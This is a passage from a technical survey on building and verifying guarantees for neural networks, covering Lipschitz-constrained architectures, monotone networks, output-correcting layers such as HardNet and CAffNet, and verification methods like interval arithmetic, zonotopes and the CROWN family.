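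One can compute the gradient by passing a vector backwards through the layers. No layer can lengthen the vector, so a final length of 1 requires every layer to preserve its length. ReLU multiplies the entries for inactive nodes by 0, so it preserves the length only if every node that affects the output is active. A network whose nodes are always active computes a linear function. Sigmoid and tanh, two older activation functions, have the same defect.

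This theorem rules out an exact |x| but doesn't establish how closely a deep network can approximate it. In practice, constrained ReLU networks seem to keep their slopes high by becoming more linear. Anil and colleagues trained such networks on handwritten digits and found that tighter Lipschitz limits caused more nodes to stay active on every image. In the worst case, about 10% did, and those nodes did no nonlinear processing.

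### Sorting instead of cutting off

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's nodes into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two, also called MaxMin, the pair (a, b) becomes (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting only rearranges values, so it preserves the length of the gradient. A MaxMin network can also compute |x| exactly using weights of norm 1 in each layer. The first layer has weights (1/√2, −1/√2) and sends x to (x/√2, −x/√2). Sorting produces (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and an output layer with the same weights turns this into |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

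Anil and colleagues compared activation functions by training networks to estimate a distance between two probability distributions. They knew that the correct distance was exactly 1 and that the best 1-Lipschitz function was a cone of slope 1. The table gives some of the estimates. FullSort sorts the whole layer as one group.

| Activation function | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
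|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

They also proved a universal approximation theorem. Networks in the family can approximate, as closely as one likes, any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For Euclidean distance, the theorem requires each row of the first matrix to have length at most 1, and the absolute weights in each row of every later matrix to add up to at most 1.

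The proof requires the family to contain a function through any two points that a 1-Lipschitz function could join, and an affine function is enough. The family must also contain max(g, h) and min(g, h) whenever it contains g and h. A network can compute these by running the networks for g and h side by side, sorting their two outputs and keeping one. The row limits always allow this, because stacking two matrices leaves each row unchanged. But stacking can increase the Euclidean norm. For example, two rows that each consist of the single number 1 form a column of norm √2.

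So the theorem does not cover networks whose matrices all have Euclidean norm at most 1, including networks with the orthogonal matrices that most certified image classifiers use. Anil and colleagues left that case open, though in their experiments they found no 1-Lipschitz function that such GroupSort networks failed to approximate.

The theorem also gives no bound on how large the network must be. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau, 2021) shows that, under the same row limits, MaxMin networks can exactly represent every 1-Lipschitz function made of finitely many linear pieces. To approximate an arbitrary 1-Lipschitz function of d inputs between 0 and 1 to within ε, the paper's construction uses on the order of (2√d/ε)^(d²) nodes. For ε = 0.1, that is about 640,000 nodes with two inputs and 7 × 10¹³ with three. These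 are upper bounds, and much smaller networks may suffice, but the construction itself is far too large to use for images.

Sorting larger groups can reduce the number of layers needed. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (Cohen, Huster and Cohen, 2019) proved that three layers with FullSort are enough when one measures changes by the largest coordinate. Its two-layer networks failed to learn a simple surface made of three planes, which suggests that two layers are too few, but the paper does not prove this.

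### ReLU with a skip connection

ReLU can in fact compute |x| within the limit if the layer also passes its input along unchanged. For a single number,

x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|.

ReLU on its own loses the negative inputs, but here the added x, called a skip or residual connection, preserves them. The general form of this layer is

x ↦ x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. To see that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, take two inputs x and y. Between them, ReLU changes each node's value by some fraction, from 0 to 1, of the change in that node's input. Put these fractions on the diagonal of a matrix D. The outputs then differ by (I − τWᵀDW)(x − y). The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of I − τWᵀDW lie between −1 and 1, and the layer cannot lengthen the difference. The SLL layers described earlier have this form.

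With W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (max(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₂)), as MaxMin does. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) uses this to prove that residual ReLU networks can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded set. The theorem considers only networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole, but it puts no limit on the linear map before the residual layers. Inspecting the weights therefore doesn't show whether a network is 1-Lipschitz, and the theorem doesn't give the proof of compliance that the a priori route requires.

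A second theorem in the same paper does put explicit limits on every matrix. For d inputs, the network needs a width of only d + 3, and only its depth has to grow. It carries a copy of its input from layer to layer beside a running maximum and minimum, so it can bring in the linear pieces of the target one at a time. This architecture is new, though. Existing residual networks usually limit the first linear map to norm 1, and Murari and colleagues say their theory does not show that such networks are universal.

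One can also keep the plain ReLU network and improve the bound. Shi and colleagues compute each layer's norm over only those nodes that could be active together, excluding combinations where two nodes have inputs that are exact negatives of each other. This gives a bound of 1 for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and 1 instead of 1,024 for ten copies of the tent function. In November 2026 they proved that deeper ReLU networks can approximate any sufficiently smooth function to any accuracy while this bound stays fixed. For x² on the interval from 0 to 1, whose true constant is 2, a bound of about 2.33 is enough at any accuracy.

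In general, the fixed bound depends on the number of inputs and the smoothness of the target (roughly, how many times it can be differentiated), and it need not be close to the target's own constant. With d inputs, the theorem also requires a smoothness of more than d/2 + 1. That is more than 6 for ten inputs and more than 1,537 for a CIFAR-10 image. The result therefore suits regression with a few inputs better than image classification.

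### Several outputs at once

All of these Euclidean theorems concern networks with one output, but a classifier has one for each class. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no universal approximation theorem for 1-Lipschitz functions with several outputs. The usual proof doesn't carry over because it builds targets from maxima and minima, and vectors have no natural order. Murari and colleagues do approximate such targets, but with networks that may have a Lipschitz constant above 1. Anil and colleagues have a result for several outputs, but only for changes measured by their largest coordinate.

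A designer can avoid the problem by building a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class, but this makes the certified radius about 29% smaller. A perturbation δ can change two separate scores by up to ‖δ‖ each, in opposite directions, so the radius for a margin M is M/2 instead of M/√2.

### Monotone networks

With ReLU, nonnegative weights exclude even more. They give only convex functions, those whose graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. In symbols, h is convex if

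h(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t·h(x) + (1 − t)·h(y) for every t between 0 and 1.

Each input is a linear function of itself and therefore convex. A sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights, plus a bias of either sign, is convex. Applying ReLU to a convex function h keeps it convex. Since ReLU never decreases, ReLU(h(tx + (1 − t)y)) is at most ReLU(t·h(x) + (1 − t)·h(y)), and since ReLU is itself convex, that is at most t·ReLU(h(x)) + (1 − t)·ReLU(h(y)). Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that the whole network is convex, whatever its size.

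The function f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) from the opening section passes through 0, 2 and 3 at x = 0, 1 and 2. A convex function g has g(1) ≤ (g(0) + g(2))/2. If g is within e of f between x = 0 and x = 2, then 2 − e ≤ 1.5 + e, so e is at least 0.25. The straight line 1.5x + 0.25 already achieves this error. A ReLU network with nonnegative weights is convex, so it can do no better than a straight line on this target, however many nodes it has.

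One remedy is an activation function that levels off on both sides, such as a threshold, which is 0 below some value and 1 above it. Thirty threshold nodes with positive weights, each adding a step of 0.1, form a staircase that stays within 0.1 of f. Functions of several inputs need more layers. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and Depth of Monotone Neural Networks*, proved that networks of depth 2 cannot fit some monotone data sets, and that depth 4 is always enough. The best earlier construction needed depth d + 1 for d inputs. Activation functions that level off on both sides make training harder because they are flat almost everywhere, and their gradient is zero or close to it where they are flat.

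Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, mix several activation functions in each layer. Some nodes use a convex function such as ReLU, some use its mirror image −ReLU(−z), which equals min(0, z) and bends downwards, and some use a bounded function assembled from the two. One mirrored node is enough to recover f on the interval from 0 to 2:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + min(0, x − 1) + 1.

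Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that the bounded function is unnecessary. Nonnegative weights can approximate every monotone function if the activation functions level off on alternating sides, for example on the left in one layer, as ReLU does, and on the right in the next. They also noticed that reversing the sign of the weights has the same effect as mirroring the activation function. A designer can therefore keep ReLU throughout and require all weights to be negative or zero. Each linear layer then reverses the direction of change, and an even number of reversals gives an increasing function. With all four weights equal to −1,

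f(x) = 3 − ReLU(2 − x) − ReLU(1 − x).

With one hidden layer, such a network can only bend downwards, but deeper ones can bend both ways.

Another design uses a Lipschitz bound. In *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2023) take a network g whose slope in each input lies between −λ and λ, and add λx for every input x in which the result should be monotone. The slope in that input is then at least −λ + λ = 0, so the result is monotone in it. The weights of g can have either sign. On the interval from 0 to 2, f(x) = x + min(x, 1), which has this form with λ = 1 and g(x) = min(x, 1).

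This design is as expressive as the Lipschitz network inside it. If a monotone target has slopes between 0 and 2λ, subtracting λx leaves slopes between −λ and λ, which a GroupSort network can approximate. The theorem of Anil and colleagues applies here if input changes are measured by the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. However, the designer has to choose λ in advance, and the model's slope can never exceed 2λ. Kitouni and colleagues used the design to classify particle decays at CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

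Even a universal family may need far more nodes than an ordinary network. Mikulincer and Reichman proved that ordinary threshold networks can approximate some monotone functions with a number of nodes polynomial in the number of inputs, while networks with nonnegative weights need more than polynomially many nodes to approximate the same functions. Their proof draws on similar results about logic circuits without NOT gates. It relies on every node being monotone, so it does not apply to the design of Kitouni and colleagues, which requires only the final sum to be monotone. Another way to avoid needing the extra nodes is to leave the weights unconstrained and check monotonicity after training.

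### Attention

Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, pose a harder problem because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer receives a list of vectors called tokens, each representing a piece of text or a patch of an image. For each token, it computes the dot product with every token in the list, then outputs an average of the tokens weighted in proportion to the exponentials of those dot products.

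Suppose the tokens are the single numbers x, a and −a, and every weight matrix is 1. The output for the first token is

(x·exp(x²) + a·exp(ax) − a·exp(−ax)) / (exp(x²) + exp(ax) + exp(−ax)).

At x = 0 this expression is zero, and its slope is (1 + 2a²)/3. For a = 10 the slope is 67, and for a = 100 it is 6,667. Since a can be arbitrarily large, no constant bounds the slope for all inputs. This happens because x affects both the weights and the values they multiply. If the tokens are bounded, a finite constant exists, but in this example it grows with the square of their maximum size.

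Brau and colleagues describe several replacements for standard attention. One uses the negative squared distance between two tokens instead of their dot product, which gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound gets worse as the list of tokens grows. Another rescales the attention scores during training. LipsFormer (2023) replaces every component of the transformer that has no finite constant. It uses a scaled cosine similarity instead of the dot product and replaces the usual normalization step, whose constant becomes arbitrarily large for tokens with nearly equal entries. These changes have been more useful for stabilising training than for certification. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

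*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) applies the idea behind the residual ReLU layer to attention. The layer subtracts η times the weighted average from the token x, and uses one matrix A both to compare tokens and to form the average. The derivative of that average with respect to x is a covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and the maximum of ‖Ay‖² over all possible tokens y. If η is at most 2 divided by that maximum, the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x when the other tokens, however many there are, stay fixed. With A = 1 and tokens between −10 and 10, η can be at most 0.02.

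Changing the other tokens also changes the output by a bounded amount, but this bound depends on the network's depth and the range of the inputs instead of being 1. Furuya and colleagues proved that transformers built this way can approximate every single-output function that satisfies matching limits on both kinds of change. Using the guarantee in a real network requires knowing the largest ‖Ay‖ that can occur at every layer, because it determines the permitted η. Furuya and colleagues acknowledge that this maximum is hard to estimate and may be hard to certify.

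## Can rules about outputs be built in?

The constraints described so far limit a network's weights to control how its output changes from one input to another. But many requirements apply to each input separately. For example, a robot's speed command must stay within what its motors can deliver, and the ACAS Xu networks must not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Both requirements have the form "for input x, the output must lie in the set C(x)", where C(x) may change with x.

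### Penalties and final layers

The obvious way to teach a network such a rule is to add a penalty to the training loss. Suppose an output y must not exceed 1, but a noisy training example has the label 1.2. With a squared error and a squared penalty of weight λ, the loss on that example is

(y − 1.2)² + λ·max(0, y − 1)².

The value of y that minimises it is 1 + 0.2/(1 + λ). A larger λ shrinks the violation, but no finite λ removes it. If every label obeys the rule, this conflict disappears, but the penalty still acts only at the training inputs.

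In *HardNet*, Min and Azizan (2024) trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested them between −2 and 2, with rules that excluded certain regions of outputs. Adding a penalty for breaking the rules raised the average largest violation from 3.16 to 3.70.

A final layer that maps every possible output into C(x) avoids both problems. In the two-part proof, transfer is the fact that the layer's result lies in C(x) whatever numbers the earlier layers produce. Compliance means that the layer is in place and its assumptions hold at every input. The rule therefore holds for all weights, even before training. HardNet, which has such a layer, never broke a rule in the same test. Its mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for the plain network, partly because the rules supplied information about regions without training data.

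### HardNet's correction

For a single linear rule a·y ≤ b, where a and b may depend on x, the layer replaces the output y with

y − a·ReLU(a·y − b)/‖a‖².

ReLU(a·y − b) is the amount by which y breaks the rule. It is zero for an allowed output, so the layer leaves that output unchanged. For the rule y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, a = (1, 1), b = 1 and ‖a‖² = 2. The output (0.7, 0.5) adds up to 1.2, which is 0.2 over the limit, so the layer subtracts 0.2/2 = 0.1 from each number. The result is (0.6, 0.4), the nearest allowed point.

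Control researchers already used this formula for single rules. HardNet extends it to several at once, written b_low ≤ Ay ≤ b_high, where each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one rule. The corrected output is

y + A⁺[ReLU(b_low − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − b_high)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Multiplying it by A shows that it obeys the rules. Since AA⁺ = I, the result is Ay plus the bracket. Adding the bracket raises any value of Ay that is too low to its lower bound, lowers any that is too high to its upper bound, and leaves the rest unchanged.

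HardNet does not always correct an output to the nearest allowed one. If we add the rule y₁ ≤ 0.8, which (0.7, 0.5) already satisfies, HardNet then keeps y₁ at 0.7 and returns (0.7, 0.3), although (0.6, 0.4) obeys both rules and is closer.

Min and Azizan assume that at every input, at least one output satisfies all the rules. They also assume that the rows of A are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. Otherwise, AAᵀ has no inverse. Independence means that A can have no more rows than the model has outputs, though each row can have both a lower and an upper bound.

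They also prove a universal approximation theorem, which holds when the set of inputs is closed and bounded and the matrix A varies continuously with the input x. If the plain networks can approximate every function in some class, the corrected networks can approximate every function in that class that obeys the rules. The proof compares the network's output y with the target's output t. Since t breaks no rule, y can break the rules by at most an amount proportional to ‖y − t‖, so the correction is small whenever the original error is small. The error after correction is at most 1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖ times the error before it.

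That factor can be large if two rules are nearly parallel. For the rules y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + 0.01y₂ ≤ 1, it is about 400. The output (1, 10) exceeds the limit on y₁ + 0.01y₂ by 0.1, but HardNet holds y₁ at 1 and so has to move y₂ from 10 to 0. The output (0.9, 10) is allowed, so HardNet leaves it unchanged. The correction therefore increases the distance between the two outputs from 0.1 to about 10.

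In one test, Min and Azizan trained networks to solve optimization problems with 100 variables, 50 equality constraints and 50 inequality constraints. Among valid solutions, lower objective values are better. DC3 is an earlier method that reduces constraint violations through repeated gradient steps.

| Method | Objective | Largest inequality violation | Equalities violated, out of 50 | Time (ms) |
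|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional optimizer | −14.28 | 0 | 0 | 1,182 |
| Plain network | −27.43 | 12.1 | 50 | 0.3 |
| Network with penalty | −13.13 | 0 | 50 | 0.4 |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| HardNet | −14.10 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |

The plain network beats the optimizer only because its solutions are invalid. HardNet comes within about 1.3% of the optimizer's objective and is more than 170 times faster.

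A rule about the current output can also keep a whole trajectory safe. Let h be a function of a robot's position and heading that is negative in every unsafe state. If h never falls faster than at the rate αh, for some positive constant α, it cannot drop below zero. For a robot whose motion depends linearly on its controls, this condition is a linear rule about the controls. Min and Azizan used two such rules to steer a simulated robot around two obstacles. They scored each controller on a combination of distance from the target and control effort, where lower is better. HardNet scored 519 and kept to both rules. A standard safe controller scored 948, and a network with a penalty scored 480 but broke the rules.

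### More rules than outputs

A robot with two controls can easily face more than two rules at once, for instance from three obstacles and two speed limits. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed the limit on the number of linear rules.

Suppose the rules are y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, y₁ ≤ 0.8 and y₂ ≤ 0.8. The coefficient matrix A has three rows and two columns, so AAᵀ has no inverse. Using the pseudoinverse instead changes the output (0.7, 0.5) to about (0.63, 0.43), which still adds up to more than 1.

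CAffNet instead considers every subset of the rules that has no more members than there are outputs. It treats the rules in each subset as equations and moves the output to a point that solves them. It discards any candidate that breaks another rule, then returns the nearest remaining one. The example has six subsets. Three give forbidden points, such as (0.8, 0.8), and the others give (0.6, 0.4), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), of which (0.6, 0.4) is the nearest. Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one candidate always obeys every rule if any output does. When the equations have more than one solution, as when a single rule on two outputs gives a whole line of them, a second trained network can choose a different solution. CAffNet has a universal approximation theorem like HardNet's.

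The drawback is the number of subsets, which can reach 2^m − 1 for m rules. Zhao and colleagues tested CAffNet on an optimization task with five outputs and eleven inequalities, counting each equality as two. That makes 1,023 subsets. CAffNet solved 1,000 problems in 1.3 seconds without a violation, while a conventional optimizer took 26 seconds. HardNet took under 2 milliseconds but violated nearly all the equalities, because the task did not meet its assumptions. On HardNet's own 100-variable problems, CAffNet would have to try about 10⁴⁵ subsets. A version that tries only single rules and the largest subsets cut the running time by about 45%, but it would still have far too many subsets to try on HardNet's problems.

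The other tests used a function with one output and four bounds, and a robot that had to avoid three obstacles. The robot obeyed every rule, but the quantity it was meant to minimize was about twice as high as with the networks that hit obstacles. When Zhao and colleagues trained the robot's network without the layer and added it only afterwards, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. Training with the layer in place lets the network adapt to the layer's corrections.

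### Curved rules and separate regions

HardNet also has a version for convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. It solves an optimization problem every time it runs to find the nearest allowed output. Other nonlinear rules are harder to build in, because there may be no practical way to find the nearest allowed point.

Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, approach such rules in steps. Each step replaces the rules with linear approximations at the current output and makes a damped version of HardNet's correction:

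y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹r.

Here r lists the current violations, J holds the derivatives of the constraints, and ε > 0 limits the size of the step. For the rule y² ≤ 1, starting from y = 2 with ε = 0.3, the first three steps give 1.264, 1.038 and 1.003. y gets closer to 1 with each step but never reaches it.

HardNet++ therefore satisfies the rules only to a tolerance. Its proof of convergence assumes that some allowed output exists and that the constraints have a finite Lipschitz constant. It also assumes that the gradient of the total violation, V = ½‖r‖², has a finite Lipschitz constant L and is not close to zero while V is large. Under these assumptions, if ε is greater than L/2, V shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step.

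Goertzen and colleagues tested the method by planning ten steps of a robot's motion around an obstacle, with 50 variables and 80 constraints. The objective value of its plans averaged 1.4% above the optimum, compared with 13.6% for DC3. After 500 iterations, the largest remaining violation was 0.058 for the equations of motion and 0.006 for the obstacle rule. The theorem does not cover this test, which used an ε of 0.3. Most positions appear in two of the equality constraints, so L is at least 2 and ε would have to exceed 1. An engineer could still measure the remaining violation at run time and reject any plan whose violation exceeds the tolerance.

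Some rules allow outputs in several separate regions. Similarly, the ACAS Xu rule can be met in more than one way. To avoid "clear of conflict", at least one of the other four pieces of advice must have a better score. Each of these four comparisons is a linear rule, and meeting any one of them is enough. The allowed set is not convex, because the average of two allowed lists of scores can be forbidden.

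*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles sets of allowed outputs made up of several convex pieces with flat sides. A classifier network estimates the distance from the output to each piece. ShardNet rules out pieces that are empty for the current input, picks the one that seems nearest, and moves the output to the closest point in that piece. A badly trained classifier may lead it to pick a distant piece and make an unnecessarily large correction, but the result is still allowed. The proof requires only that at least one piece be nonempty for every input.

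The tests used a very simple system, an object on a line whose acceleration the controller sets. The controller had to imitate a given formula without leaving a safe region made of two pieces. ShardNet's mean squared error was 0.3, compared with 0.8 for a method that retrains a network until it is safe. In a harder test, another trained network defined safe regions with thousands of pieces. For two of these regions, a verifier had proved that the object could always remain inside, and every simulated trajectory was safe. For a region without that proof, about 20 of 3,000 trajectories broke the safety rule.

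### Overestimating by design

All these layers can only work if C(x) is available while the system is running. Suppose f(x) is the true braking distance of a vehicle and a model must never underestimate it. Then C(x) contains every number from f(x) upwards, so the layer needs f(x) to enforce the rule. But if the layer could compute f(x) quickly, the model would be unnecessary.

Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, solve this problem for quantities that are monotone in every input. They divide the input domain into boxes. The model g must be monotone too, and its value at the lowest corner u of each box must be at least the true value at the highest corner v. For every x in the box,

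g(x) ≥ g(u) ≥ f(v) ≥ f(x).

Suppose braking distances are 10, 40 and 90 metres at 10, 20 and 30 metres per second. For the box from 10 to 20, the model must give at least 40 metres at a speed of 10, so it also gives at least 40 at a speed of 15, where the true distance is 22.5. Narrower boxes allow tighter estimates. With boxes 1 metre per second wide, the model must give at least 25.6 metres at a speed of 15, which is the true distance at 16.

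The network has nonnegative weights and uses tanh rather than ReLU, which would make it convex. Its training loss penalises underestimates more than overestimates, but the proof does not rely on that penalty. Verifying compliance requires checking the signs of the weights and one inequality per box. If any inequalities fail, adding the largest shortfall to the output bias corrects them all.

The number of equal boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Gauffriau and colleagues reduce this number by splitting boxes only where f varies a lot, but the method still suits only a moderate number of inputs. The proof also assumes that the true braking distance never falls as any input rises. If it did, the last inequality could fail.

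### A checker attached to the model

Some methods, such as SMLE, train a model to satisfy input-output rules. A run-time checker leaves the model unchanged and replaces forbidden answers. Nishino, Nakamura and Yasuda (2022), in *Generalization Analysis on Learning with a Concurrent Verifier*, describe the rule as a function c(x, y) that equals 1 if answer y is allowed for input x and 0 otherwise. For example, a recommender system might exclude some items based on the user's attributes. If the model's answer is forbidden, the checker can return the highest-scoring allowed class instead. With K classes, this takes at most K evaluations of c. The checker works with any classifier, as long as every input has an allowed answer. Text generators use similar constraints to force chosen keywords into a sentence.

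Replacing answers may affect accuracy. Suppose the family of models contains one that is always right, training finds a model with an error rate of at most ε, and engineers then add the checker. Nishino and colleagues prove that this model's error rate with the checker is at most ε above the lowest error rate that any model in the family has with the same checker. If the rule forbids some correct answers, the checker causes errors that no choice of model could avoid.

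If no model in the family is perfect, the result can fail even when the rule never forbids a correct answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and model A is wrong on 10% of inputs and model B on 15%, so training picks A. If the rule forbids all of B's wrong answers and none of A's, adding the checker would make B perfect but leave A wrong on 10% of inputs.

Training with the checker in place lets engineers compare models as they will behave in use. Nishino and colleagues show that certain standard bounds on the gap between training error and error on new data still hold when the checker is added, whatever the rule. These bounds depend on how well a family of models can fit random labels. Training error may still rise, because a rule that contradicts some of the labels forces mistakes on those examples.

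### The limits of correcting outputs

A layer or checker can enforce a rule only if it can evaluate the rule at run time from the input and the output. "Never label a pedestrian as road" cannot be enforced this way, because deciding whether the image shows a pedestrian is the network's own task. Enforcing rules about motion also requires an accurate model of the machine. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee does not ensure that the rules are complete or that the system model is correct.

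Robustness is different because it compares the outputs at two inputs. Suppose x and x′ are close together and the rule allows both "cat" and "dog" for each. A checker that handles one input at a time will accept "cat" at x and "dog" at x′, even though this pair violates robustness. To prevent this, C(x) and C(x′) would each have to contain the same single label, so whoever wrote the rule would have to choose that label in advance.

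Nishino and colleagues propose something similar for a fixed list of stored inputs. The checker requires any new input close to a stored one to get the same answer. Because the stored answers are fixed, this is a rule about a single input. But it covers only inputs close to a stored one, and no answer can satisfy it for an input close to two stored inputs with different answers.

Bae, Roh and Choi faced the same difficulty in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025), which concerns observers, programs that estimate a system's hidden state from measurements. They wanted any two runs of an observer with similar measurements to converge, which is a condition on pairs of inputs. They applied HardNet's correction to a larger network that receives both inputs and returns both outputs. The observer in use receives only one input, so they trained it to agree with the larger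 network. The condition therefore holds for the observer only up to the largest remaining disagreement over all possible pairs. Training measures this disagreement only on sampled pairs, so a complete proof would need a separate bound on it.

Constraints on the weights, such as a Lipschitz bound, apply to every pair of inputs. A correction layer can weaken such a bound. With the nearly parallel rules above, for example, HardNet made the difference between two outputs about 100 times larger.

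An allowed output can also be wrong. If the correct values are (0.1, 0.2), the output (0.6, 0.4) obeys the rule y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 but is far off. Likewise, a layer that stops a collision-avoidance network from answering "clear of conflict" still lets it give four other pieces of advice, including turns in the wrong direction.

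## How is a property proved on a network that is already trained?

Most trained networks have neither constrained weights nor a correction layer. They may still have the property an engineer wants, but the proof then has to come from the weights themselves. The methods for finding such a proof range from a few cheap calculations to an exhaustive search, and the small network from the opening section is enough to show how they differ:

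f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

Suppose again that f estimates a stopping distance from a load, and that the estimate must never exceed 3. This holds because f rises steadily and reaches exactly 3 at x = 2. A verifier has to prove it from the weights rather than from the graph. The two hidden nodes have values p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 1), so f = 2p − q.

### Enclosing the values

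Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound for each node from the ranges of the nodes before it. Since x lies between 0 and 2, so does p. The input to q lies between −1 and 1, so q lies between 0 and 1. The upper bound on 2p − q is then 4 − 0 = 4, and the lower bound is 0 − 1 = −1. The interval [−1, 4] contains every output, but it doesn't prove that f ≤ 3.

An output of 4 would need p = 2 and q = 0 at the same time. But p is 2 only when x is 2, and then q is 1. Interval arithmetic records only the range of each node, so it loses the fact that both nodes depend on the same x.

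This calculation is a simple case of abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed for ordinary programs in the late 1970s. Because it works with a relaxation, it is sound but incomplete. It always finishes, but it may raise a false alarm about a correct program. Urban and Miné show that false alarms need not be common. Engineers use Astrée, an analyser based on abstract interpretation, to check aircraft software of up to a few million lines for run-time errors, with very few false alarms.

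More precise enclosures keep track of some of the dependence on x. CORA and PyRAT, two of the verifiers described by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, use zonotopes, which express all the nodes' values as linear expressions in shared variables plus error terms. A common zonotope method encloses a ReLU between two parallel lines. For q the lines are (x − 1)/2 and x/2. Because f subtracts q, the lower line gives an upper bound on f:

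f ≤ 2x − (x − 1)/2 = 1.5x + 0.5 ≤ 3.5.

That is closer to 3 but still too high. When an enclosure fails like this, the verifier can only return the set it computed and the answer "unknown". It has found no counterexample, and in this case none exists.

### Choosing better lines

Linear bound propagation doesn't require the two lines to be parallel. Over the range of q's input, the best upper line is still x/2, which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For the lower line, any slope α between 0 and 1 will do, because q ≥ α(x − 1) holds on both sides of the bend. So

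f ≤ 2x − α(x − 1).

The right-hand side is largest at x = 2, where it equals 4 − α. Setting α = 0 gives a bound of 4, the same as intervals give, and α = 1/2 gives 3.5, the same as the zonotope. Setting α = 1 gives f ≤ x + 1 ≤ 3, which proves the property.

The best slope depends on the network and the property being checked, so verifiers search for it. The best-known methods of this kind are the CROWN family. One of them, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier remains sound even if the search stops early or finds poor slopes.

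In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's nodes. To get an upper bound, it replaces each node that has a positive weight with its upper line and each node that has a negative weight with its lower line. This turns the bound into a weighted sum of the previous layer's nodes, and the verifier repeats the step until only the inputs remain. It then sets each input to the top or bottom of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient. Contributions from the same input add up or cancel before this last step, whereas interval arithmetic loses precision by bounding them separately. The lines at each node depend on the range of that node's input, so the verifier must bound those ranges first. Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processors.

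Linear bounds are sound but incomplete, even with the best slopes. Let x range from −4 to 2 instead. It is still true that f ≤ 3, but now the ReLU in p bends within the range too, and its best upper line is (x + 4)/3. The bound becomes

f ≤ 2(x + 4)/3 − α(x − 1),

which equals 4 − α at x = 2 and 5α at x = −4. Raising α lowers the value at one end and raises it at the other. The best compromise, α = 2/3, gives about 3.33, so no choice of lines proves the property.

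### Splitting into cases

One can also prove the property on the original range by splitting the range at x = 1, where q switches on. For x up to 1, f equals 2x, which is at most 2, and for larger x, f equals x + 1, which is at most 3. For the wider range, one can split at x = 0. To the left of 0, both nodes are off and f = 0. The part to the right is the problem already solved with α = 1.

Branch and bound automates this. The verifier computes a bound for the whole region and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it splits the region in two and repeats this on each part, discarding a part once it proves the property there. It also tests individual points in case one violates the property.

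A verifier can split the range of an input or the state of a node. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, as in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each once would produce 2^3072 boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLU nodes on larger networks.

Splitting inputs also requires a reasonably good bound on each part. Suppose a verifier cuts the range from 0 to 2 into slices of width w and uses only interval arithmetic. On the last slice, p can reach 2 and q can be as low as 1 − w, so the bound is 4 − (1 − w) = 3 + w. With twenty slices of width 0.1, the verifier can prove that f ≤ 3.1, but it cannot prove that f ≤ 3 with any finite number of equal slices.

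Splitting on a node means considering separately the inputs that switch it on and those that switch it off. In each case the node becomes linear. In a deep network, however, the inputs that switch a node off rarely form a box, so the verifier needs another way to use that information. Take the case where q is off. Then f = 2x, which can be as large as 4 on the whole range, but x ≤ 1 in this case, so β(1 − x) cannot be negative for any β ≥ 0. Adding it gives another valid bound:

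f ≤ 2x + β(1 − x).

When β = 2, the right-hand side is 2 for every x, which is the exact maximum for this case. β-CROWN attaches such a multiplier to every split and optimizes the multipliers along with the slopes.

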